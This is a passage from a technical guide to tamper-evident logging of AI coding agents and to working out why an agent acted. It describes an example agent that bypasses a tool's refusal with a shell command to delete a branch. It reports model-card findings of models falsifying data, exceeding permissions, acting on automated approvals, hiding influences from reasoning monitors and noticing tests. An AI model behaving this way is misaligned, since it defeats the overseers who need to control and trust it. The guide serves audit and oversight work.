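Here i is the entry's number. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents from a separate machine, builds its log this way. Suppose the nightly run's log has four entries, with four-character codes standing in for the real 64-character hashes.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00, run starts under revision 3 | `0000` | `7c1e` |
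| 2 | 02:05, GitHub tool refuses to delete `legacy-tests` | `7c1e` | `b40a` |
| 3 | 02:06, agent opens a shell | `b40a` | `19f3` |
| 4 | 02:07, shell command deletes `legacy-tests` | `19f3` | `e85d` |

An intruder changes "refuses" to "offers" in entry 2 to hide that the agent worked around a refusal. The check fails because the altered entry produces a different hash, perhaps `52c6`, which doesn't match the stored `b40a`. If the intruder also replaces the stored hash, the check still fails because entry 3 records `b40a` as the previous hash.

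If the intruder deletes only entry 4, the remaining entries still link together, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, therefore lets its verifier compare the log with a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. If the team had stored the final hash `e85d` and the entry count 4 on another system, this comparison would reveal the deletion. Without them, the log looks as if the run crashed at 02:06.

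An intruder can also defeat the first check by changing entry 2 and then recalculating the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4. The new chain is consistent, and again only the outside copy of `e85d` reveals the change.

Signatures make such a rewrite harder. The logging service signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries. Signatures don't expose the missing entry 4, though, because the signatures on the first three are still valid.

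The last measure, anchoring, means sending the latest hash to a place that the log's administrator can't change. After the deletion, an intruder has 53 minutes to rewrite the log if the team sends the hash at 03:00, but only five if the logging service sends it when the run ends at 02:12. Anchoring also doesn't prevent false entries, because an intruder who already controls the logging service can write them before the hash is sent.

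### Events that were never written

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains, so it can't reveal an event that was never logged. Suppose the logging software records tool calls but misses the shell command at 02:07. The log then has three entries, the outside copy holds `19f3` and the number 3, and every check succeeds.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the framework of Nian and colleagues from single actions to general claims, such as "every external action is logged". Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no audit can support such a claim without an independent record, one that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach.

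A claim about every action an agent takes is easier to disprove than to support. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, this email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every external email sent that month to an approval. For another email, the agent's log shows no approval and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour, so the firm cannot determine from these records whether a person approved it.

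The example team can test its claim, "our log contains every branch the nightly agent deletes", by comparing its log with GitHub's list of deletions. It should check each record for deletions missing from the other. A deletion that appears only in GitHub's list is an omission, while one that appears only in the agent's log could be a failed attempt or a fabricated entry.

*Hearsay* (2026) describes a tool that automates this kind of comparison. The tool treats the harness, the software around the model that carries out tool calls and usually writes the run's record, as untrusted. A separate process logs every request to the model and every reply in a hash-chained ledger, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Two checks then find items that appear in the ledger but not in the harness's record, and the reverse. Each record format needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines.

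The software comparison mattered because people who received the ledger answered questions about the run no better than before. They mostly quoted the agent's own words from the ledger, which can prove only that the agent produced those words. A team that adds a second log but relies on a person to read both may gain very little.

### Keeping the agent away from its log

An agent can add false entries to its log if it has write access, and remove true ones if it has delete access. It might delete old logs just to free space on a full disk, without meaning to hide anything. The PocketOS agent also showed how readily an agent will use a powerful credential it happens to find. The nightly run should therefore have no credential that can change the log or its settings. This is hard to arrange if the run uses Dana's account and Dana administers the logging system.

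A collector outside the agent's container can receive the agent's log messages, add the time, entry number and session identifier itself, and store the agent's text as a quotation. A misled agent could still send nonsense, but it couldn't backdate an entry or write one in another agent's name.

Somebody may also switch logging off. Because the nightly job runs on a fixed schedule, the collector can alert a maintainer if no record has arrived by 02:30. For the triage job, the team can compare the number of issues opened each day with the number of runs recorded.

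Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the natural point at which to check an agent's authority and collect evidence about it. No single collection point sees everything, however:

| Collection point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Each tool call, its arguments and its result | Shell commands and scripts that don't use the gateway |
| Model proxy | Every prompt and reply | Whether the requested action happened |
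| Network proxy | Each connection's destination, time and size | The content of encrypted requests, unless it decrypts them |
| Receiving service | The change itself and the account behind it | Attempts that never reached the service |

For the deleted branch, the gateway's log would show the refused attempt at 02:05, the network proxy's log would show a connection to GitHub at 02:07, and GitHub's log would show the deletion. GitHub's record is the best independent one because the team's own agent and administrators can't edit it, but the team has to copy it within a week because GitHub keeps Git events only that long. Claude Tag's best-effort network export couldn't serve as the independent record because it may drop entries.

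The team also has to decide what the agent may do if the collector fails. For this job, it makes sense to let the run keep reading and testing but to block all writes, because a missed night of updates does less harm than an unrecorded change.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype that combines these measures, with timings for each. For every action, the prototype records the proposed call, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code involved, and any delegation from another agent. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because this varies between providers and providers may forbid customers to log it.

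The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, normally of 100. Within a batch it hashes the events in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree and the last hash is its root. To prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100, the company has to supply only seven other hashes, so an auditor can check the deletion without seeing the other 99 events. Each batch's root M is then combined with the result for the previous batch:

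```
R_t = SHA256(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))
```

The recorder publishes R and a link to the previous batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. The events themselves stay private.

In tests with 10,000 synthetic events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for a plain text log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch, which the recorder then had to sign. For the nightly run's 40 calls, recording would take about 2 milliseconds, plus the occasional signature. That is less time than Aegis, the tool from *Auditable Agents*, takes to check a single call, so speed isn't a good reason to leave out a hash chain.

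Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With batches | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Create a second version of the history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

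The chain missed only changes to the final entry, for the same reason that the example chain didn't reveal the loss of entry 4. These results confirm that the code works, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a capable intruder. The simulated intruder evidently didn't recalculate the later hashes after an edit, or the chain alone would have detected nothing. After a real break-in, detecting that entries had been removed from the end of the log would still require a copy on another machine.

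The named fields may be more useful from day to day than the cryptography. When the researchers searched the plain log for a particular policy check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct one. A mature logging product would probably have done better than plain text, but the example team could add such fields this week without any hashing.

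### A blockchain or a simpler witness

Anchoring to a blockchain costs less than people might expect. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing 1,000 batches cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Publishing one hash after each nightly run would therefore cost about $2,500 a year on Ethereum and 84 cents on the cheaper network. The team should publish after every run rather than wait for 100 events, because at 40 events a night an entry could stay unprotected for two days.

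The team could get most of the same protection from a simpler witness by sending each final hash to a storage account that another department controls, or to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that append-only storage and a hash chain are enough for internal audits. They also accept that a timestamping authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have already agreed on an auditor.

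A timestamp proves that a hash existed at a certain time, but a dishonest company could have two versions of its log stamped and later show whichever suits it. A blockchain can reduce this risk because the recorder's first entry for a batch counts, and a conflicting one is public evidence of misconduct. *NovaFabric* (2026), another system for recording agent runs, deals with the same problem without a blockchain by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

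The strongest case for a blockchain is a dispute between companies that didn't choose a witness in advance, for example after one company's agent passed a harmful task to the other's. They would still need to know which blockchain address belongs to the recorder, and someone must have kept the events and proofs, since the published hash can't restore a lost log. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that only their blockchain version let a neutral outsider verify the record, but they didn't test a timestamping authority or a system of witnesses. For this team's two jobs, another department's storage account is probably enough.

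### Personal data and secrets

A complete trace of the triage job contains whatever people put in their bug reports, which can include customers' email addresses, screenshots of accounts and configuration files with live passwords. The usual protections for such data all take something away from an investigator:

| Protection | Benefit | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redact text before storing it | Secrets never enter the log | The removed text may include the instruction that misled the agent |
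| Let few people read the full text | The evidence survives with less exposure | Delay, while the maintainer on duty waits for someone with access |
| Delete old records | Old data can't leak | No evidence for problems discovered later |

The team can reduce these costs by keeping different records for different lengths of time. The mutation log is small, contains little from outsiders and may matter years later, so the team can keep it for a long time. It can delete full traces sooner and keep a summary of the times, tools and results. The drawback is that an agent could obey a hidden attack after the trace of the original event has been deleted, since many of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found stayed online for months.

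Deletion must also leave the hash chain intact, because any missing entry looks like tampering. *aiAuthZ* therefore hashes a digest of each message instead of the message itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted message, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but can't read the deleted message. Very short texts, such as phone numbers, need the same keyed fingerprints as secrets.

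The flight recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so a company can give an auditor the keys for three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But the recorder derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read everything in the batch. Destroying one event's key doesn't erase the event as long as the recorder can derive that key again. Destroying the batch key makes up to 99 other events unreadable unless the team encrypts them again first. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that whether destroying keys satisfies European data-protection law on erasure depends on the case.

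### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act lists specific contents for the records only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

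Article 19, in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. An authority can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

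Six months is longer than some products' defaults. GitHub's search of agent activity covers 180 days, at least a day too few, and its log of Git events covers far less. However, Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, outside witnesses or any other check that a log is complete.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July. The new dates are:

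| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

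One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, will describe common logging capabilities and a shared way to structure the records. On 5 June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that it had just reached the final-draft stage. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the European standard refers to the international one and covers how to choose which events to log according to risk and what to tell deployers about logs. The plan is for the EU to recognise the European standard officially, after which companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act.

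### Ordinary triggers

The example team's jobs almost certainly fall outside these duties, because sorting bug reports and proposing library updates aren't among the listed high-risk uses. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used only for automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, also isn't a safety component of a product. This exemption doesn't apply if a failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

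The type of trigger does not affect the classification. If the same webhook service started an agent to rank candidates whenever a job application arrived, the company would be using AI in employment and should expect the logging duties to apply from December 2027. The triage job could also move closer to that category if the team let the agent judge colleagues' past performance and assign issues accordingly.

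For ordinary triggers, the company has to choose its own retention period, subject to its contracts and to data-protection law. That law covers personal data in a log whether or not the AI is high-risk. If a company runs both kinds of trigger on one platform and keeps every log for six months for simplicity, it will probably store strangers' bug reports, and any passwords in them, for longer than the triage job needs.

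## What the records show about intent

Suppose the team has kept every record of the run on 1 December and confirmed that nobody altered them. The maintainers know that `dependency-agent` deleted the branch `legacy-tests` at 02:07, while following unapproved instructions that someone had saved with Dana's API key. They still don't know why it did so. They can use the records to answer some versions of that question much better than others, partly because people use "intent" to mean several different things.

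### Recorded purpose, stated reasoning and actual cause

The recorded purpose is the written reason for the trigger, given by the people who set it up or approved it. The stated reasoning is the explanation the agent writes during the run or afterwards. The actual cause is whatever in the model and its input produced the action.

| Sense of intent | Relevant records | What they can establish | What stays open |
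|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded purpose | Prompt, pull request for the edit, approval, mutation log | What people wrote and approved, and when | What they wanted but didn't write down |
| Stated reasoning | Reasoning text, pull-request descriptions, later answers | That the model generated these words at a certain point | Whether the words describe what produced the action |
| Actual cause | Saved inputs and settings, plus repeated runs | How often the action occurs when one input changes | What caused one particular run |

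The nightly job's recorded purpose is easy to find but lacks detail. In revision 3, the agent's instruction was to fix failing tests. Whoever saved that revision skipped the pull request, so there is no written reason for the change.

Even a brief statement of an agent's purpose is useful, because reviewers can compare it with the agent's settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a simulated task in which a user asked the model to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests, open pull requests and merge them under certain conditions. The model gave the helper access to every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. A reviewer who compares the request with these settings can see that the model went too far, but not why.

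Some monitoring tools blur these categories. Zheng and colleagues use "intent stream" for everything AgentSight intercepts between people and the model, both the prompts with people's instructions and the model's replies. Neither is the actual cause of what an agent did. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace lists what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer that.

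### Whether an agent has intentions

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can have intentions. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has them if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and a coding agent arguably qualifies. John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. On his view, any purpose an agent seems to have belongs to the people who build and use it.

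The maintainers don't need to choose. They can replace "Did it mean to delete the branch?" with questions that Dennett and Searle could both accept:

- Did the prompt, or anything else the agent read, call for a deletion?
- Did the agent's reasoning identify the branch as unmerged work before the command ran?
- How often does an agent with the same inputs delete the branch?
- Does it still do so if someone removes one of those inputs?

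Nian and colleagues similarly audit actions such as tool calls, approvals and file changes, and don't try to recover every internal state of the model.

Human intentions still matter. If someone stole Dana's key to cause damage, the company may have to prove that intent to the police or an insurer. The restored wording at 02:10 would be part of that evidence, whether or not the agent had intentions of its own.

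Intent is harder to judge in cases of suspected sabotage. OpenAI acknowledges that when a model performs badly, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or was holding back. Experiments can still narrow the possible explanations. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs, where the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. The explanation evidently affected the model's behaviour, a finding that doesn't depend on whether the model "wanted" anything.

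### Three explanations for one deletion

The maintainers consider three explanations for the deleted branch. The prompt may have been badly written, so that deleting the branch was a plausible way to follow it. The agent may have read injected text, perhaps in a library's release notes, that told it to delete the branch. Or the prompt and inputs may have been fine and the model made an error, such as confusing two branches.

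Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H after the team finds a piece of evidence E:

```
P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [sum of P(E | Hi) × P(Hi) over all explanations]
```

P(H) is the probability of explanation H before considering the evidence E, and P(E | H) is the probability of finding E if H is true. The figures here are illustrative. The team starts with 40% for the prompt, 20% for injected text and 40% for the model's own error.

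The action log contains an entry for the deletion. If the log is reliable, that entry would be there whichever explanation is true, say with a probability of 99%. For the prompt, the rule gives:

```
(0.99 × 0.40) / (0.99 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.40) = 0.40
```

The log entry does not help the team choose between the explanations for the deletion, because it is 99% likely under each one. A thousand more entries confirming the same deletion would not help either. The team needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another.

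In the table below, each cell after the first row gives the assumed chance of finding the evidence under that explanation, followed by the explanation's updated probability:

| Evidence, in the order the team finds it | Badly written prompt | Injected text | Model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| The action log lists the deletion | 99% → 40% | 99% → 20% | 99% → 40% |
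| The revision in force told the agent to fix failing tests | 80% → 73% | 20% → 9% | 20% → 18% |
| The saved inputs contain no instruction to delete anything | 99% → 79% | 10% → 1% | 99% → 20% |
| The trace shows that the agent had made a temporary branch, `legacy-tests-tmp`, and left it in place | 5% → 25% | 5% → under 1% | 60% → 75% |

The trigger revision is evidence that the prompt was at fault, because the prompt's wording was new on the night of the failure. The trace makes it more likely that the agent confused the two branch names, since an agent trying to clean up after itself would have deleted the temporary branch.

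The result would have been different if the release notes had contained a hidden instruction to delete old test branches. Suppose the chance of finding such an instruction is 90% if injected text was the cause and 1% otherwise. The probability that injected text was the cause would then rise from 9% to 90%, leaving 8% for the prompt and 2% for the model's own error. The nightly run has no payload, so this evidence has to come from the pages and files it read. In a triage run, the team would check the payload first.

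Other details don't help establish intent, even when they seem to show a deliberate act. After its first attempt to delete the branch failed at 02:05, the agent used a shell command. An agent might try again after a refusal whether it was following its prompt, obeying a stranger or confusing two branches.

A trace can make a model's error fairly obvious. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a research agent kept calling a search tool with incorrect arguments and received the same error each time. AgentSight's second model identified the repeated error from the trace.

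The example wrongly treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although a vague prompt can make a model's error more likely. It also multiplies the probabilities of the pieces of evidence as if they were independent under each explanation. The 20% starting figure for injected text is far too high for an average project, judging by the one-in-3.3-million rate that Nakibly and Babo found. But the 1% chance of finding a hidden instruction by coincidence is also too high, which pushes the result the other way. The team shouldn't report "75%" as a measurement. The calculation is more useful for deciding which record to look at next.

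### How often reasoning reveals an influence

The trace may also contain the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps that current models often write in ordinary language before they act. If the chain of thought at 02:05 reads "the temporary branch is no longer needed", that looks like strong evidence of intent, but how strong it is depends on how often such text reveals what influenced the model.

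To test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

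Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Some of the variation comes from the measurement, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

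In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are much shorter and leave most things out.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the same gap in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted answer. Reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of them, with rates ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The rate was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose reasoning was the most open in Young's test. A pull-request description is more like the answer than the reasoning, so it may not mention everything that affected the change.

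OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) introduced a broader set of tests. In each, a second model, the monitor, reads another model's reasoning, its actions or both, and answers a question about them. The question might be whether a planted hint changed the model's answer, which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many of the other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, and longer reasoning generally helped.

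Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether a monitor's reliability depends on how a model is influenced. They gave seven reasoning models a task with and without an irrelevant "nudge", such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. The nudge was either a passing comment (implicit) or came with the user's instruction to act on it and hide having done so (explicit). A monitor based on GPT-5, which had been told exactly which nudge to look for, then read the models' reasoning.

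| Task | Implicit nudge detected | Explicit nudge detected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 16% | 62% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and poems | 57% | 68% |
| Choosing a library for a coding task | 93% | 94% |

The fourth task used hard multiple-choice questions, and the nudge was a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers. The monitor caught only 5% of the changed answers for six of the models but 75% for Grok 3 Mini.

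An explicit instruction to hide something usually appeared in the reasoning, which made detection easier. A casual remark was harder to catch, and injected text can look just as casual.

The coding result is encouraging for the nightly job, which also has to choose between libraries. But adding an instruction to treat non-engineering context as background noise lowered detection from 93% to 57%. A team might add a similar instruction to protect its agent from irrelevant text. In several of the tests, such instructions made the reasoning less revealing without removing the influence.

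These figures may overstate how much the models left out. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes, a model that gives the expected answer after such a change might have given it anyway, in which case there was no influence to report.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allowed for this by measuring how often the answer appeared without the influence. They asked small open-weight models to diagnose thyroid patients from 22 details, then removed one detail and asked again, generating batches of 1,000 responses for each version. They calculated the smallest share of correct answers that must have depended on the detail:

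```
R = (rate with the detail − rate without it) / rate with the detail
```

If a model is correct 50% of the time with a detail and 40% without it, the detail influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a field called "query on thyroxine" at least 24%. The model almost never presented either as a factor in its reasoning.

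Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of giving these answers without reasoning first. This rules out the explanation earlier researchers had suggested for such omissions, that the model has already settled on its answer and writes the reasoning to justify it. Further tests suggested that the two details influenced the answers mostly by subtly biasing the reasoning without appearing in its text. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters and the tasks were harmless, so the exact rates may not apply to a large coding agent.

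OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra covers a much more capable model. On the *Monitoring Monitorability* tests, the model's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, some of it empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared texts of similar length, but not in a test called Destructive Actions. In that test, a planted change affected what the model did, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which is uncomfortably close to the case of the deleted branch.

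GPT-6 Astra can also write reasoning unrelated to its task. When OpenAI told it to think about anything except a trivia question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide the reasoning that a difficult task needs, but an easy action, such as deleting a branch, may not need any written reasoning.

### Full reasoning and summaries

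Customers often can't get the full chain of thought. Duzan and Cooper Stickland received the complete text from Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b. For the three Claude 4.5 models they tested, Anthropic's API returned only a summary. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save everything the model generates.

Outside evaluators face similar limits. Apollo Research could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on two of the three days it spent testing that model, but could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

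If a summary of the model's reasoning doesn't mention the release notes, the model may not have written about them, or the summary may have left that part out. The log should therefore record whether the reasoning is complete or summarised, so that investigators know when an omission could come from the summary.

### Explanations requested afterwards

Someone who opens the session at 09:00 and asks the agent why it deleted the branch will almost certainly get a fluent answer. The language model generates that answer from the text now in its context, which includes the earlier conversation, the rules and the question. It keeps no private memory of the computation that led to the command. It can only infer what is no longer in its context, such as reasoning the software has discarded.

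The wording of a question also affects the agent's answer. Asking "Which safety rules did you break?" invites a list of broken rules, and asking "What did the release notes tell you to do?" invites the agent to blame the release notes, even if they were harmless.

After the PocketOS deletion, the agent confessed to guessing about the staging environment. In the text quoted by Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), it also wrote that it hadn't read the cloud host's documentation and told the founder, "you never asked me to delete anything".

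An investigator could check the agent's statement about the documentation against the list of pages it opened, and its statement about the request against the saved prompts. The second check matters because, in Business Today's own account, the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". If the session's log contains such a command, the agent's statement about the request is wrong.

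The agent's reported guess is harder to check. If the agent had written "this will affect only staging" before sending the request, that would be decent evidence that a false assumption contributed to its decision. Written afterwards, the same words may be a reasonable interpretation of the transcript that another model could have produced. A team could test this by asking a different model to explain from the transcript what went wrong. If its explanation is much the same, the first agent's answer probably contains no special knowledge of the cause.

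An agent's later answers can also be false. When Apollo Research asked GPT-6 Astra follow-up questions about falsified data, the model sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them.

Asking the agent is still worthwhile because its answer may point the maintainers to a file or command they overlooked. They should save the trace first, ask neutral questions and store the reply with its own date. If they file it with the 02:07 records, someone may later mistake it for reasoning recorded during the run.

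### Running the agent again with one change

A more direct way to study the cause is to change one input, rerun the agent and see whether it still deletes the branch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody should attribute an agent's behaviour to something in its history without evidence from such an experiment or from a method that such experiments have validated. A transcript can show that the release notes came before the deletion, but not whether the deletion would have happened without them.

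*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for such experiments. The tool keeps the steps before a chosen point as they were, changes the action, tool result, conversation history or model at that point, and lets the agent continue from there many times. It can also change nothing and rerun the model at that step, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance there.

An agent usually decides on a damaging action before the step that carries it out. Shah therefore looks for the last point at which having the agent choose again still clearly changes the outcome. For example, if choosing again at 02:05 often saves the branch but choosing again at 02:07 hardly ever does, the investigation should concentrate on what the agent had read by 02:05.

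*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) also recommends keeping the earlier steps fixed, because a complete rerun may go differently for reasons unrelated to the change. But fixing them can hide part of the prompt's effect. The agent had been following revision 3 since 02:00, and that revision's wording may have led it to create the temporary branch. To measure the whole effect, the team has to run each version from the beginning enough times to average out chance differences.

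Suppose it does this in a disposable copy of the repository, with these illustrative results:

| Version | Runs that deleted the branch |
|---|---|
| Same prompt and inputs | 20 of 50 |
| Earlier instruction to leave a library alone if its tests fail | 2 of 50 |
| Same prompt, without the release notes | 19 of 50 |

The prompt makes a large difference and the release notes almost none. For the prompt, Bürger and colleagues' formula gives R = (0.40 − 0.04) / 0.40, or 90%. This is consistent with the trace, which suggested that the model confused two names. An agent told to leave failing tests alone has little reason to create a second test branch, so it has fewer chances to confuse the names.

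A single rerun of each version would have shown very little. If the agent deletes the branch 40% of the time, two runs with identical inputs will have different outcomes 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The team could easily change a harmless line, see the branch survive and wrongly conclude that the line had caused the deletion.

Even with 150 runs, the team can't establish what caused the one on 1 December. Bürger and colleagues explain that fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, doesn't solve this. A small change to the input can alter an early word and send the rest of the run in a different direction, even if the model treats the change as irrelevant. The team can say that the new wording greatly increases the chance of a deletion and was probably responsible, but it can't rule out that this run was one of the few that would have deleted the branch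 anyway.

Rebuilding the original conditions is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested saved snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and when the researchers saved and restored it, every difference disappeared. A team rerunning an agent therefore has to compare an unchanged rerun with the original record, as well as check that the copies agree.

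That experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model. Shah notes that hosted models can give different results even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. Shah's tool therefore reports how often replayed actions match the originals. Its published validation covers only two artificial examples with known causes. The validation uses imitation tools because real ones could send another email or delete another branch.

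The agent may also notice that a rerun isn't real, and might then leave the branch alone. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had two models generate new endings with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's endings received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing models on the same inputs, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models.

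These experiments get harder as time passes. If the provider retires the model, a rerun can only show how its successor behaves. A library's author may edit the release notes, and the repository changes every day. Saved inputs help, but the team should still start any experiments within days. At 12 minutes each, 150 runs take 30 hours of agent time, which is reasonable after a serious loss but excessive for a wrong label on an issue.

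### Whether to log reasoning

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended that developers log agents' reasoning alongside their inputs, tool calls and results. They wanted the logs to cover how an agent breaks down its goal, which plans it rejects and how retrieved information influences its decisions. An action log can't show the rejected plans, because the agent never carried them out.

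Reasoning can also distinguish cases that otherwise look identical. In simulated tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission to go beyond its task, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, it had identified the replies as automated in its reasoning. Without that text, an investigator might have assumed that the model mistook them for a person's consent. This distinction is valuable for a job that runs at 02:00, when most replies are automated.

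The weakness is that the influence of retrieved information, one of the things the Singapore group wanted to capture, is also something that models often leave out. Silence in the reasoning can mean very different things. Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning mentions injected text 1% of the time when the text had no influence, and otherwise at the rates Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured for casual nudges:

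| Where the disclosure rate comes from | Rate | Odds of influence if the reasoning mentions the text | Odds if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% | Multiply by 16 | Multiply by 0.85 |
| Coding | 93% | Multiply by 93 | Multiply by 0.07 |
| Coding, with the instruction to ignore "noise" | 57% | Multiply by 57 | Multiply by 0.43 |

A mention in the agent's reasoning is strong evidence in every row. The absence of a mention is almost uninformative in the first row but quite informative in the second. The team doesn't know which row describes its own agent, but it could find out by planting harmless nudges in a test repository and counting how often the reasoning mentions them.

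Logging also has drawbacks. Any full trace carries privacy risks, some providers ban logging reasoning, and readers may trust a clear explanation more than they should. Telling the agent that someone will check its reasoning could backfire. In one of OpenAI's tests, just mentioning a monitor led GPT-6 Astra to shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

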